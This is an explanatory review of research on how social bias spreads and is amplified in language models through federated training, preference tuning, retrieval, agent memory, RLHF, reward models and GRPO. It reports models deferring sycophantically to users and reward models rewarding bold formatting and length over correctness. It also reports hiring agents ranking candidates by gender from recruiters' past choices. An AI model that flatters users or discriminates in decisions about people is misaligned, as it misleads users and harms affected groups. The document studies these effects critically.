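Filtering is harder when nobody can see all the data. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together without sharing their records. Each trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting weight changes to a server, which combines them. In *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave some participants text with stereotypes and discriminatory language and others clean text. They tested biased shares of 33%, 66% and 100% of the data, and even 33% significantly affected the shared model.

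How the server combined the changes also affected how much bias spread. FedAvg averages them, while FedAdam uses the average but adapts the step size for each weight. FedAdam consistently spread the least bias, scoring up to 15% lower than FedAvg on CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to matching ones about another group. Mixing biased and neutral text produced scores 5–7% higher than keeping them apart. The paper's remedy, Bias-Aware Model Aggregation, modifies the combining step and reduced bias across the models and algorithms tested.

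CrowS-Pairs measures stereotyped language, so these results don't show how much a shared lending model's decisions would change. But *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning* describes how such a change could go unnoticed. In its experiments, a few participants' bias against under-represented groups spread to all participants through a small number of weights.

Some researchers report that training on a task left bias unchanged, but the evidence can be thin. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a model write ten answers to each question, ranked them by the model's confidence, and trained it to favour the most confident ones. They concluded that this doesn't amplify bias. Their test used prompts from XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. GPT-4o, another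 model, judged the answers and preferred the trained model's 50.73% of the time after training on arithmetic and 51.82% after training on common-sense questions.

An even split shows only that GPT-4o rated overall quality on those prompts as similar. The test doesn't compare how the model treats two groups, so a model could become much harsher towards one of them and still score 50%. Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that training a model on its own confidence may reinforce its existing biases. Testing the model on counterfactual pairs before and after training would be better.

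### Reducing one bias can worsen another

Developers also fine-tune models to make them fairer. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, did this for gender and measured how fairness changed for other attributes. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. They trained on 3,847 gender questions from the BBQ benchmark, each turned into two pairs, and tested on 961 other gender questions and all the questions in BBQ's other categories.

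One ambiguous scene, for instance, mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is a good teacher. The preferred answer in both pairs is "not answerable", while the rejected answer is the man in one pair and the woman in the other.

| Average change in accuracy | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | +14.52% | +7.56% | +3.69% |
| Scenes that contain the answer | +26.40% | +11.43% | +5.46% |
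| Ambiguous scenes | +2.81% | +3.68% | +2.93% |

With all questions combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models. But on ambiguous scenes about physical appearance, it fell significantly in all three. Llama's accuracy also fell on ambiguous scenes about sexual orientation and disability. Tuning a model to treat one attribute more fairly can change how it treats another, an effect computer scientists call bias spillover.

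The declines did not show in the overall figures because the gains elsewhere were larger. For example, if accuracy on one attribute rises from 60% to 80% on scenes that contain the answer and falls from 90% to 80% on ambiguous ones, the average rises from 75% to 80%.

The training data may explain this result, though Paraschou and colleagues didn't test that explanation. Half of the gender scenes rewarded the model for naming a person. A model that learns to name someone more readily will do better when the scene contains the answer and worse when it doesn't. The training data also included ambiguous gender scenes, which would teach the model not to guess about gender, but no ambiguous scenes about physical appearance.

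Lower accuracy on ambiguous scenes means the model guesses more often, but the guesses may not follow the stereotype. The study reports accuracy but not BBQ's bias score, so its results don't show whether the models became more prejudiced about appearance or just more prone to guess. Some of Mistral's improvement came from learning the answer format, since before training it often failed to reply with a single letter as instructed. That makes its decline on appearance harder to dismiss, because after training it gave more valid answers to those ambiguous questions and still got fewer right. The models were trained and tested on the same benchmark with one tuning method, so it is unclear how far the result generalises.

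Other evidence suggests that spillover is common and can either improve or worsen fairness. Chen and colleagues, cited by Paraschou and colleagues, found that improving conventional classifiers' fairness for one attribute reduced it for others in 57.5% of scenarios on average. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested debiasing methods on language models across four types of bias and found both helpful and harmful spillovers. It suggests addressing the types one after another, starting with those least entangled with the rest, but leaves this for future work.

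### Refusals that hide a preference

A model can also improve its fairness score by declining to answer. In *Bias Similarity Measurement*, Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026) compared 30 language models, including 12 pairs of a raw model and its instruction-tuned version, which is trained to follow requests in conversation. For each pair, they took the ambiguous BBQ questions on which the raw model had named a person and counted how often the tuned model answered "unknown" instead. Some of Google's tuned Gemma models did so on more than half of these questions.

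"Unknown" is the right answer to an ambiguous question, so this is an improvement. But Jeong and colleagues also used UnQover, whose ambiguous questions offer only two people to choose between, and stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small models. GPT-4o mini often answered "unknown" on BBQ but leaned towards women on UnQover.

A model can become more biased while refusing more often. Suppose that a raw model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 30 stereotyped choices, 30 that go against the stereotype and 40 "unknown", which is the correct answer. After tuning, it gives 25, 5 and 70. Its accuracy has risen from 40% to 70%, but its BBQ bias score has risen from 0 to 20, because the new refusals mostly replaced answers that went against the stereotype. Jeong and colleagues found this pattern in Llama 3.2 3B, using bias scores averaged across BBQ's categories, where positive scores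 mean that answers lean towards the stereotype.

| Model | Ambiguous, raw | Ambiguous, tuned | Answer given, raw | Answer given, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 | 1.38 | 31.37 | 4.78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.95 | 0.51 | 14.31 | −1.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.95 | 15.71 | 17.67 | 30.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 | 5.83 | 2.69 | 8.62 |

Instruction tuning greatly reduced bias in some models and increased it in the smallest ones. The reduction in Llama 3.1 8B can't be due to refusals alone, because the scores for scenes that contain the answer exclude "unknown" answers.

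Jeong and colleagues argue that tuning mostly changes what models say and leaves their internal representations intact. They compared matching layers in raw and tuned versions and found very similar internal activity, at 0.94 or above on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This is suggestive, but the measure covers everything a model represents about a question, so a change confined to associations with gender could have large effects and barely lower the score.

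The UnQover result matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot can say it doesn't know which of two people is the better engineer, but an agent that has to shortlist one of them can't, so a low bias score on BBQ may be a poor predictor of the agent's choices.

### Retrieved documents

Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) showed in *No Free Lunch* that retrieval does not preserve a model's fairness training, even though it leaves the weights unchanged. They tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with document collections in which 0% to 100% of the entries were unfair. One task was to predict from a student's record whether they were a strong reader. In the fully unfair version of the collection for this task, every girl had a high score and every boy a low one.

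Fairness generally declined as the share of unfair documents rose, and a 20% share was enough to produce biased answers. Unfair documents about one category could also make answers about another more biased, even when the documents about that second category were fair. Answers about religion and disability were especially vulnerable, while answers about physical appearance and socioeconomic status sometimes became less biased.

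Removing every unfair document didn't fully solve the problem, because retrieval still made all four models less fair on the reading task and the two GPT models less fair on BBQ's age, gender and socioeconomic categories. Hu and colleagues found that the models said "I do not know" less often and chose biased answers more often, and suggest that retrieved text makes a model more confident.

The contents of the clean BBQ collection may have contributed, since it consisted of scenes that contained the answer, each paired with the correct person. A model facing an ambiguous scene was therefore given similar scenes in which naming someone was correct, much like the models that Paraschou and colleagues fine-tuned. A collection that also included ambiguous scenes answered with "unknown" might do less harm.

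Having another model summarise the retrieved text before use reduced bias more than any other adjustment tested. Reordering the results by relevance had little effect. The comparison measured how toxic the models' dialogue was, so the findings may not carry over to decisions. The models are also old, and the Llama models got fewer than half of the BBQ questions right. Their answers looked fair because they were nearly random.

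### Hiring agents that remember past choices

Unlike a fixed document collection, a memory is about the particular person the agent works for. Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025), in *From Personalization to Prejudice*, tested how this affects recruitment. They created 1,000 simulated recruiters with 10,000 job postings between them. For each posting, they drew four to ten real biographies from the same profession and picked one as the recruiter's past choice, based on its fit and the profession's gender balance. A recruiter for a mostly male profession therefore tended to have a memory of choosing men.

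The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, summarises the recruiter's memory, turns a short request into a fuller query and a job description, finds the 20 candidates whose biographies match best, and re-ranks them using the memory. Bias can enter at each of these stages. According to GPT-4.1, used as a classifier, 73% of the memory summaries favoured or disfavoured a gender, and 60.5% of the queries mentioned a gender preference.

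Gharat and colleagues measured how much attention men and women would get from someone reading down the list. The candidate at rank r gets a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), scaled so that the 20 weights add up to 1. First place gets 14% of the attention and twentieth place 3%. The table shows men's share of the attention, split by whether the recruiter had previously chosen men or women.

| Set-up | Search, chose men | Search, chose women | Re-ranked, chose men | Re-ranked, chose women |
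|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ignores memory | 83% | 61% | 84% | 51% |
| Same, but with 10 men and 10 women | 53% | 52% | 58% | 40% |
| Search uses memory without gender | 61% | 37% | 68% | 30% |
| Search uses memory with gender | 61% | 26% | 69% | 21% |
| Gender words removed everywhere | 55% | 39% | 56% | 40% |

Memory can't have caused the gap of 22 percentage points in the first row, because the search didn't use it. Recruiters who had chosen men were mostly hiring for jobs with more male candidates. The second row removes this problem by starting with equal numbers of men and women. Re-ranking with memory then widened the gap from 1 point to 18, which is the clearest evidence in the study that memory itself creates a disparity.

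When the search used a memory that included gender, the gap between recruiters was 35 points, and re-ranking widened it to 48. But the search with memory also gave men less attention than the search that ignored it. Even in the lists of recruiters who had chosen men, men's share of the attention fell from 83% to 61%, closer to an even split. Whether memory amplified bias here depends on whether bias is measured by the gap between recruiters or by men's share of the attention in a given list.

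Removing gender words from the memories and biographies reduced the gap to 16 points, and re-ranking no longer widened it. However, some clues to gender remained, such as "actress" and "husband". Re-ranking still increased the number of candidates ranked below less relevant ones of the other gender in 57% of cases, compared with 77% before the words were removed.

The personalised lists resembled recruiters' past choices more closely than lists from the search that ignored memory, with an average similarity of 0.52 compared with 0.41. Gharat and colleagues count this as a gain in usefulness, but if a recruiter has always hired men, a list of men will also score higher. The experiment covers one round of hiring, so it doesn't show whether the agent's recommendations, once saved, would push later lists further in the same direction.

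*Memories That Discriminate* also tests hiring agents with memory and proposes a correction. It argues that safety training may not stop a model from reading a memory in a biased way when the memory contains no openly stereotyped phrases.

### Bias that builds up in long-term memory

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, followed agents over a longer period. Each agent answered 100 ordinary exam questions and saved every exchange. Another model rewrote each question with a set probability of 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%, so that the user revealed a prejudice while still asking the same exam question. The user might complain about an older colleague who couldn't learn a new tool, express patronising concern, or treat a stereotype as a statistical fact.

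After every 20 questions, the researchers stopped and tested the agent on scenarios from a new benchmark of 3,776 decisions in nine domains, including race, age and religion. The agent could consult its memory during these tests but couldn't add to it. In each scenario, it gave a score from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile, to people who differed in a single attribute. The disparity in a domain is the spread of the groups' average scores:

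spread = √( (1/K) × Σ (s_k − s̄)² )

where s_k is the average score for group k, s̄ is the mean of those averages, and K is the number of groups. Before any conversation, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave average scores of 59.9 to 62-year-olds, 71.8 to 35-year-olds and 80.8 to 23-year-olds, a spread of 8.5 points.

Ma and colleagues tested six models with three memory systems, Mem0, LangMem and Letta. Spreads generally grew over time in large models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.1, and stayed fairly flat in GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. The researchers attribute the difference to commercial safety training, although Claude-Haiku-3, which is also closed, drifted slightly more than DeepSeek-V3.1 when both used LangMem. The small Llama-3.2-3B drifted little, possibly because it makes less use of what it retrieves.

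To see whether bias spreads between domains, Ma and colleagues reran the simulation with one kind of prejudice at a time. By the 80th question, bias had increased in 70.19% of the comparisons in which the agent was exposed to one prejudice and tested on another. When exposed to remarks that poor people are unreliable, for instance, the agent often gave lower scores to members of racial minorities with identical qualifications. Exposure to prejudice about age, however, often reduced the other disparities. The researchers suggest that stories about slow older workers lead a model to give more weight to efficiency and less to traits such as religion.

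The 70% figure should be compared with about 50%, the share of comparisons that would show an increase if memory had no effect and scores merely fluctuated. It also counts small and large increases equally. Bias therefore does seem to spread across domains, but less dramatically than the percentage suggests.

A likely reason for the build-up is that memory systems give too much weight to users' beliefs. *Recalling Too Well* tested Mem0 and two other systems on scientific questions and found that models using them wrongly deferred to users two to four times as often as when given the chat history instead. Memory can also disadvantage the user it describes. In *The Personalization Trap*, several models interpreted identical emotional situations more accurately when the stored profile described a socially advantaged person.

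### Dynamic Memory Tagging

The simplest remedy is a standing instruction to ignore prejudice in past conversations. Ma and colleagues found that it helped only a little, and that the repeated warnings sometimes made the model favour marginalised groups, which also counts as a disparity.

The paper's alternative, Dynamic Memory Tagging, uses a separate model with no memory of its own as an auditor. The auditor reads a piece of the agent's memory and, if it detects possible bias, attaches a label that names the type of bias, describes the slant and suggests a correction. For example, it might label a passage as assuming that mental flexibility declines steadily with age. The idea is that models already resist open prejudice, so they should also resist hidden prejudice once a label makes it explicit. The paper is inconsistent about when the check happens. Its summary places it before the system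 saves an exchange, but its method section places it after retrieval.

The table shows how much the average spread grew by the 80th question when 30% of the questions contained prejudice.

| Agent and memory system | No remedy | Llama-3.2-3B as auditor | DeepSeek-V3.1 as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Mem0 | +5.65 | +6.25 | +2.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, LangMem | +2.31 | +1.85 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Letta | +1.72 | +1.75 | +0.98 |
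| Claude-Haiku-3, Mem0 | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.35 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, LangMem | +2.43 | +2.55 | +1.10 |
| Claude-Haiku-3, Letta | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.12 |

The stronger auditor reduced the growth in bias by between 43% and 55%, while the weaker auditor increased it in three of the six cases. A small model may be less affected by bias in memory because it doesn't detect the bias, which would also make it a poor auditor. Tagging with the stronger auditor helped in 72.6% of the individual combinations of prejudice and test domain.

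Tagging slows the growth of bias but doesn't remove the initial bias, such as DeepSeek-V3.1's 8.5-point spread by age. It also requires an extra model, the auditor, to read the memory. Ma and colleagues don't report what this costs or how often the auditor tags harmless passages.

It is also unclear whether tagging would work for Gharat and colleagues' recruiters. The auditor checks each passage separately for prejudice, and a record of a recruiter choosing a well-qualified man contains none. The bias appears only across many such records, so an auditor would have to compare them.

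## Language models tuned on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, which predicts human raters' choices between pairs of answers. When raters disagree, RLHF can make the language model almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers, even if the reward model perfectly predicts how often raters choose each answer.

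### From comparisons to a tuned model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, a 1952 rule for turning scores into win rates. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, the share of people who prefer answer 1 is

P(answer 1 wins) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The odds that answer 1 wins are therefore exp(r₁ − r₂), which depends only on the gap between the rewards. If 60% of raters prefer answer 1, the odds are 60/40 = 1.5 and the gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

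A language model trained only to maximise this reward would always give the highest-scoring answer, so a 51% majority would win every time. It might also drift into odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

E[r(y)] − β × E[ln π(y) − ln π₀(y)]

Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving answer y, π₀(y) is the starting model's, and E is the average over the tuned model's answers. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets the weight of this KL penalty.

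### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, worked out what this objective does when people disagree. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and let p be the tuned model's probability of giving answer 1 and q the starting model's. The objective is then

p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ − β [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

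Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Since r₁ − r₂ is the logarithm of the raters' preference odds, this means that

tuned odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

In general, the tuned model reproduces the raters' split only if the starting odds are even and β is 1. Here are three cases in which 60% of raters prefer answer 1.

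| Starting model's split | β | Tuned odds | Tuned model's split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70/30 | 1 | 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 | 78/22 |
| 30/70 | 1 | 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64 | 39/61 |
| 50/50 | 0.1 | 1 × 1.5¹⁰ = 57.7 | 98/2 |

With β = 1, tuning adds the raters' preference to the starting model's leaning, which can be strong enough that the tuned model mostly gives the answer most raters rejected. With a small β, tuning amplifies the raters' majority. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same formula and reports that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, an 80/20 preference becomes 99.9999/0.0001. At 0.01, a 51/49 preference becomes 98/2.

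Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned model practically ignores the minority. They focused mainly on the starting model. When they sampled two answers to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and from the smaller OPT-1.3B, the starting model's split between them was usually close to 0/100 or 100/0, while the reward model's splits were much more even. They suspect length is responsible. Every extra token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so if that number averages 0.5, an answer ten tokens longer is about 1,000 times less likely.

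I find this measurement less worrying than it looks. A model can express the same opinion in thousands of ways, so two particular sentences can differ enormously in probability even if the opinions they express are equally common. The formula still applies to opinions if all wordings of an opinion earn the same reward, but these pairs of sentences don't show that the starting model favors one opinion that strongly.

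Stopping training early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the split that maximizes the objective is skewed. Replacing the KL penalty with a related one (another f-divergence) doesn't help, because the starting odds stay in the formula.

### Matching the raters' split

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a different term, called a preference matching regulariser, so that training maximises

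E[r(y) − ln π(y)]

The average of −ln π(y) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when they are more varied. Repeating the derivation gives ln(p/(1 − p)) = r₁ − r₂, so a 60/40 preference stays 60/40. Entropy is provably the only regulariser with this property, apart from added terms that don't affect the solution.

The plain version failed on real text because most strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards a model for spreading probability over them. One sample kept repeating the word "thank". Perplexity (how unpredictable text is; lower is generally better) was 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore limited the entropy term to text whose probability under the starting model exceeds a threshold, and kept a KL-style penalty for everything else.

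The table compares this conditional version with standard RLHF at β = 1, using the best threshold tested for each model. Mismatch is the KL divergence between the language model's and the reward model's probability splits on pairs of answers.

| Model and method | Mismatch | Perplexity | Answer length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
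| OPT-1.3B, standard | 1.17 | 6.64 | 89 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B, matching | 0.89 | 6.78 | 241 | 1.57 |

Mismatch fell by 30% for Llama and 24% for OPT. The paper's headline figure of 41% for OPT comes from a test with β = 0.1, in which the rewards were divided by β before the comparison. This made the target much more lopsided than the reward model's original split. But answers more than doubled in length, and perplexity rose. Entropy fell even though the new term is meant to raise it, possibly because the model concentrated on text above the threshold. The experiments measured agreement only with a reward model, not with people.

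Slocum and colleagues take a different approach, splitting the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α and a pull towards the starting model with weight β. For two answers, this gives

tuned odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (preference odds)^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 70/30 ends at 62/38 when raters are split 60/40. Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. In practice, text quality declined at α = 1, and the method worked best with α between β and 1.

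### When the majority should win

If 60% of raters pick the right answer to a factual question and 40% pick a wrong one, a model that matched these proportions would be wrong 40% of the time. Xiao and colleagues want models to match raters' preferences this way only on prompts with no single correct answer. Slocum and colleagues add that when disagreement is random error, giving extra weight to the majority reduces noise, much as a vote does. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, and much of that disagreement is probably noise.

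Questions of taste or opinion are harder. Suppose users are split 60/40, like the raters, and the model can't tell them apart. Always giving the majority's answer (collapse) suits 60% of users, while answering at random in a 60/40 ratio (matching) suits only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But collapse never gives the minority its preferred answer, whereas matching does 40% of the time.

The unfairness is greatest when the same people are in the minority on several preferences. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. It proposes learning individual preferences, which avoids choosing between the majority and the minority.

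I doubt that agents that make decisions about people should aim to match the proportions of raters' preferences. If 40% of raters preferred a stereotyped answer, a perfectly matched model would give that answer 40% of the time. An agent that shortlisted applicants this way would also accept one applicant and reject another with an identical record.

### Whose opinions reward models favour

All of this assumes the reward model represents people accurately. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested whose opinions seven openly available reward models match most closely. One test used 493 questions from US opinion surveys, with answers from 60 demographic groups. Each reward model scored every answer option, and the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to more than two options, converted the scores into percentages.

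When the options form an ordered scale, a model's alignment with a group is 1 minus the average distance between their answer percentages. The distance depends on how much probability must move to make the two sets match, and how far. For example, if a model's split over three options is 50/30/20 and a group's is 20/30/50, 30 points must move from one end of the scale to the other, so the distance is 0.3 and the alignment is 0.7.

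How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on which model was tested. On a second dataset, of people's conversations with language models, alignment with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. The ranking of groups by how closely the models matched them was fairly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the survey questions. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. The rankings were most consistent for income groups (0.91) and hardly consistent at all for citizens and non-citizens (0.05).

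These rankings may partly reflect how divided each group is. A reward model that scored all options about equally would produce nearly even percentages, so it would look closest to the most evenly split group even though it didn't favour that group's opinions.

Stereotyping varied more between models. On a test with stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and irrelevant sentences, two of the seven reward models tended to give the stereotyped sentence the highest score, while several others showed little preference among the three, even though one was irrelevant. Prompting the models to answer as a member of a particular group didn't reliably bring them closer to that group, and they usually matched it better without the prompt. Prompting also made two models more likely to reward stereotypes.

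Elle collected most of the data in 2024. Elle didn't train language models with these reward models, so the study doesn't show how much of this ends up in a tuned model's answers.

### How training methods change a split in opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested amplification directly by controlling the opinions in the training data. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most finished high school, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else, using survey questions on which the two groups' most common answers differed. For each pair, they built 11 training sets, raising one group's share of the examples from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

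The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along five paths. Each path began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. Some continued with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of answers. Others used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. All steps before the last used evenly split data.

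If 70% of the examples contain Democrats' answers and the trained model gives the Democrats' answer on 85% of the questions where it matches either party, amplification is 15 percentage points. The table averages the results over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%. The largest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
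|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, which the models had seen in other wordings during training, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups showed amplification. On new questions, the models still leaned towards the group with more examples, but usually less than the training data did.

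SFT involves neither a reward nor a KL penalty, so the formula for RLHF can't explain why SFT amplified bias almost as much as DPO. As with image classifiers, part of the amplification came from counting only each model's most probable answer. When the researchers used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear.

Paths that ended with GRPO amplified least, even though GRPO ran without a KL penalty here and in theory should have collapsed to the majority's answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that when most of the answers sampled for a prompt agree, their rewards barely differ and the model has little to learn from. The formula describes where training would end if it fully maximised the objective, but real training can stop well short of that. Having models write out their reasoning before answering also kept their opinions much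 closer to the mixture in the data.

The researchers then tried to remove a preference that a model had already learned. A second round of SFT on roughly balanced data removed it every time. DPO on balanced data left the preference almost unchanged, which matches the formula, because even preference odds multiply the starting odds by 1. Removing a strong preference with DPO took a clear majority of opposing examples. Existing preferences were hardest to remove on the path that ended with DPO and then GRPO, which was also the path that amplified least. For 4 of 11 starting versions of Llama-3.1-8B, no mixture in the final step restored an even balance.

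A preference can also spread to other models. When smaller models were trained on a tuned model's answers to maths, general knowledge or common-sense questions, they picked up some of its leaning on opinion questions, although the training data contained none.

These results concern survey opinions. The researchers also ran the bias tests BBQ, DiscrimEval and CrowS-Pairs, and the scores didn't consistently follow the changes in opinion. A model that moves towards one party's views therefore doesn't necessarily become less fair in its decisions about people.

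### Traits mistaken for quality

A comparison records which answer a rater chose but not why. If raters often choose long, well-formatted answers because those also tend to be more informative, a reward model can learn to reward the formatting itself. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example with two answers to the question of why leaves change colour in autumn. One is short and correct, while the other is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone". FsfairX, a widely used reward model, scored the false answer slightly higher (−3.031 compared with −3.047).

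Tuning then amplifies whatever the reward model has picked up. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if a trait is over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers, it becomes more common as optimisation gets stronger. This applies both to training with a KL penalty and to best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. Suppose half of a model's answers use bold text, and bold text adds 0.2 to the reward, enough to win 55% of otherwise equal comparisons. Training with a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1 raises the share of answers with bold text to 88%.

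Shinoda and colleagues measured the effect in Google's Gemma-2-9b. A small reward model called GRM scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and they used DPO to train Gemma to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. On a standard set of test questions, Gemma's answers became 16% longer and contained 43% more bold markers.

Their remedy changes the reward model without retraining it. Using 500 examples, they looked for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five traits: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. When the reward model scores an answer, they fix these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. This approximates the score the answer would get if it were typical in those traits. In the leaf example, the change put the correct answer ahead.

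| Gemma-2-9b | Length | Bold markers | Exclamation marks | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1,323 | 14.8 | 0.42 | 40.2% |
| Tuned with GRM | 1,538 | 21.2 | 0.50 | 57.2% |
| Tuned with GRM, neurons fixed | 1,511 | 20.1 | 0.49 | 56.6% |
| Tuned with GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 0.66 | 50.0% |

The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo, in a separate test, preferred Gemma's answer to one of its own. Fixing the neurons undid only about an eighth of the increase in length and a sixth of the increase in bold text. With FsfairX as the reward model, fixing them had almost no effect on either. Subtracting a penalty for each character worked much better on length, but it made answers shorter than before tuning, increased exclamation marks and lowered the win rate. The win rate is an imperfect guide because the judge is also a language model and may favour long answers. On a version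 of the test that adjusts for length, the penalty scored highest, at 61.5%, against 59.2% for fixing the neurons and 58.8% for GRM alone.

Signs of a person's group are harder to list than formatting features such as bold markers, which a script can count. For example, if the preferred answers in the training comparisons were mostly in standard English, a reward model could learn to give lower scores to answers written in a dialect. One way to check for group bias, used in studies of reinforcement learning, is to change only the demographic cue in a prompt and see whether the reward changes.

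## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to be more helpful

Training a language model to give more helpful answers can also make it treat people more unequally by race and gender. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in one small model. They traced the unequal treatment partly to the reward model, which scored identical answers differently depending on whether the prompt mentioned a white or a black person, or a man or a woman.

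To keep bias low at the start, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never referred to a person. They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps on counterfactual pairs. In one pair, a white person and a black person ask how to reach a savings goal. The main experiment used only pairs in which race or gender should make no difference, so a good model would give both people the same advice in the same tone.

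The rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model. Training raised the model's reward on new prompts without demographic cues, which the study used to measure helpfulness. But the gap between groups in DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions grew, even though the training prompts were ordinary requests for help, not decisions about loans or jobs. Three other language models judged the trained model's free-text answers to be less even-handed than the starting model's.

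### How GRPO turns a small reward gap into different answers

GRPO repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes a group of answers to one prompt, 16 in this study.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. GRPO computes each answer's advantage, (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a KL penalty for moving far from the starting model.

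PPO, the older method, trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO replaces the critic with the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which takes less compute and is often more stable. But because GRPO compares answers only within that group, it doesn't measure whether the model gives women and men different advice.

Demir and colleagues tested how a demographic cue affects the reward model's scores. They took the starting model's answers that contained no racial or gendered words and scored each one under both prompts in its pair.

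| | Average lead of the white or male prompt | Lead for answers written for that prompt | Lead for answers written for the black or female prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.243 | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Gender | 0.236 | 0.379 | 0.088 |

The same text therefore scored about 0.24 higher on average under the white or male prompt. For race, let c be a constant preference for the white prompt, and b a bonus for being scored under the prompt an answer was written for. Then c + b = 0.331 for answers written for the white prompt and c − b = 0.153 for answers written for the other prompt, so c is about 0.24 and b about 0.09. For gender, c is again close to 0.24 and b is about 0.15.

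GRPO cancels the constant part but not the own-prompt bonus. Suppose a woman asks about mortgages, and the model writes two general answers and two tailored to women, for example by mentioning career breaks. The rewards below are invented. The middle columns subtract 0.24 from every reward. The last two columns also add 0.30 to each tailored answer, which averages 0.15 across the four answers.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward − 0.24 | Advantage | With bonus | Advantage |
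|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General A | 1.50 | +1.34 | 1.26 | +1.34 | 1.26 | +0.73 |
| Tailored A | 1.30 | +0.45 | 1.06 | +0.45 | 1.36 | +1.21 |
| General B | 1.10 | −0.45 | 0.86 | −0.45 | 0.86 | −1.21 |
| Tailored B | 0.90 | −1.34 | 0.66 | −1.34 | 0.96 | −0.73 |

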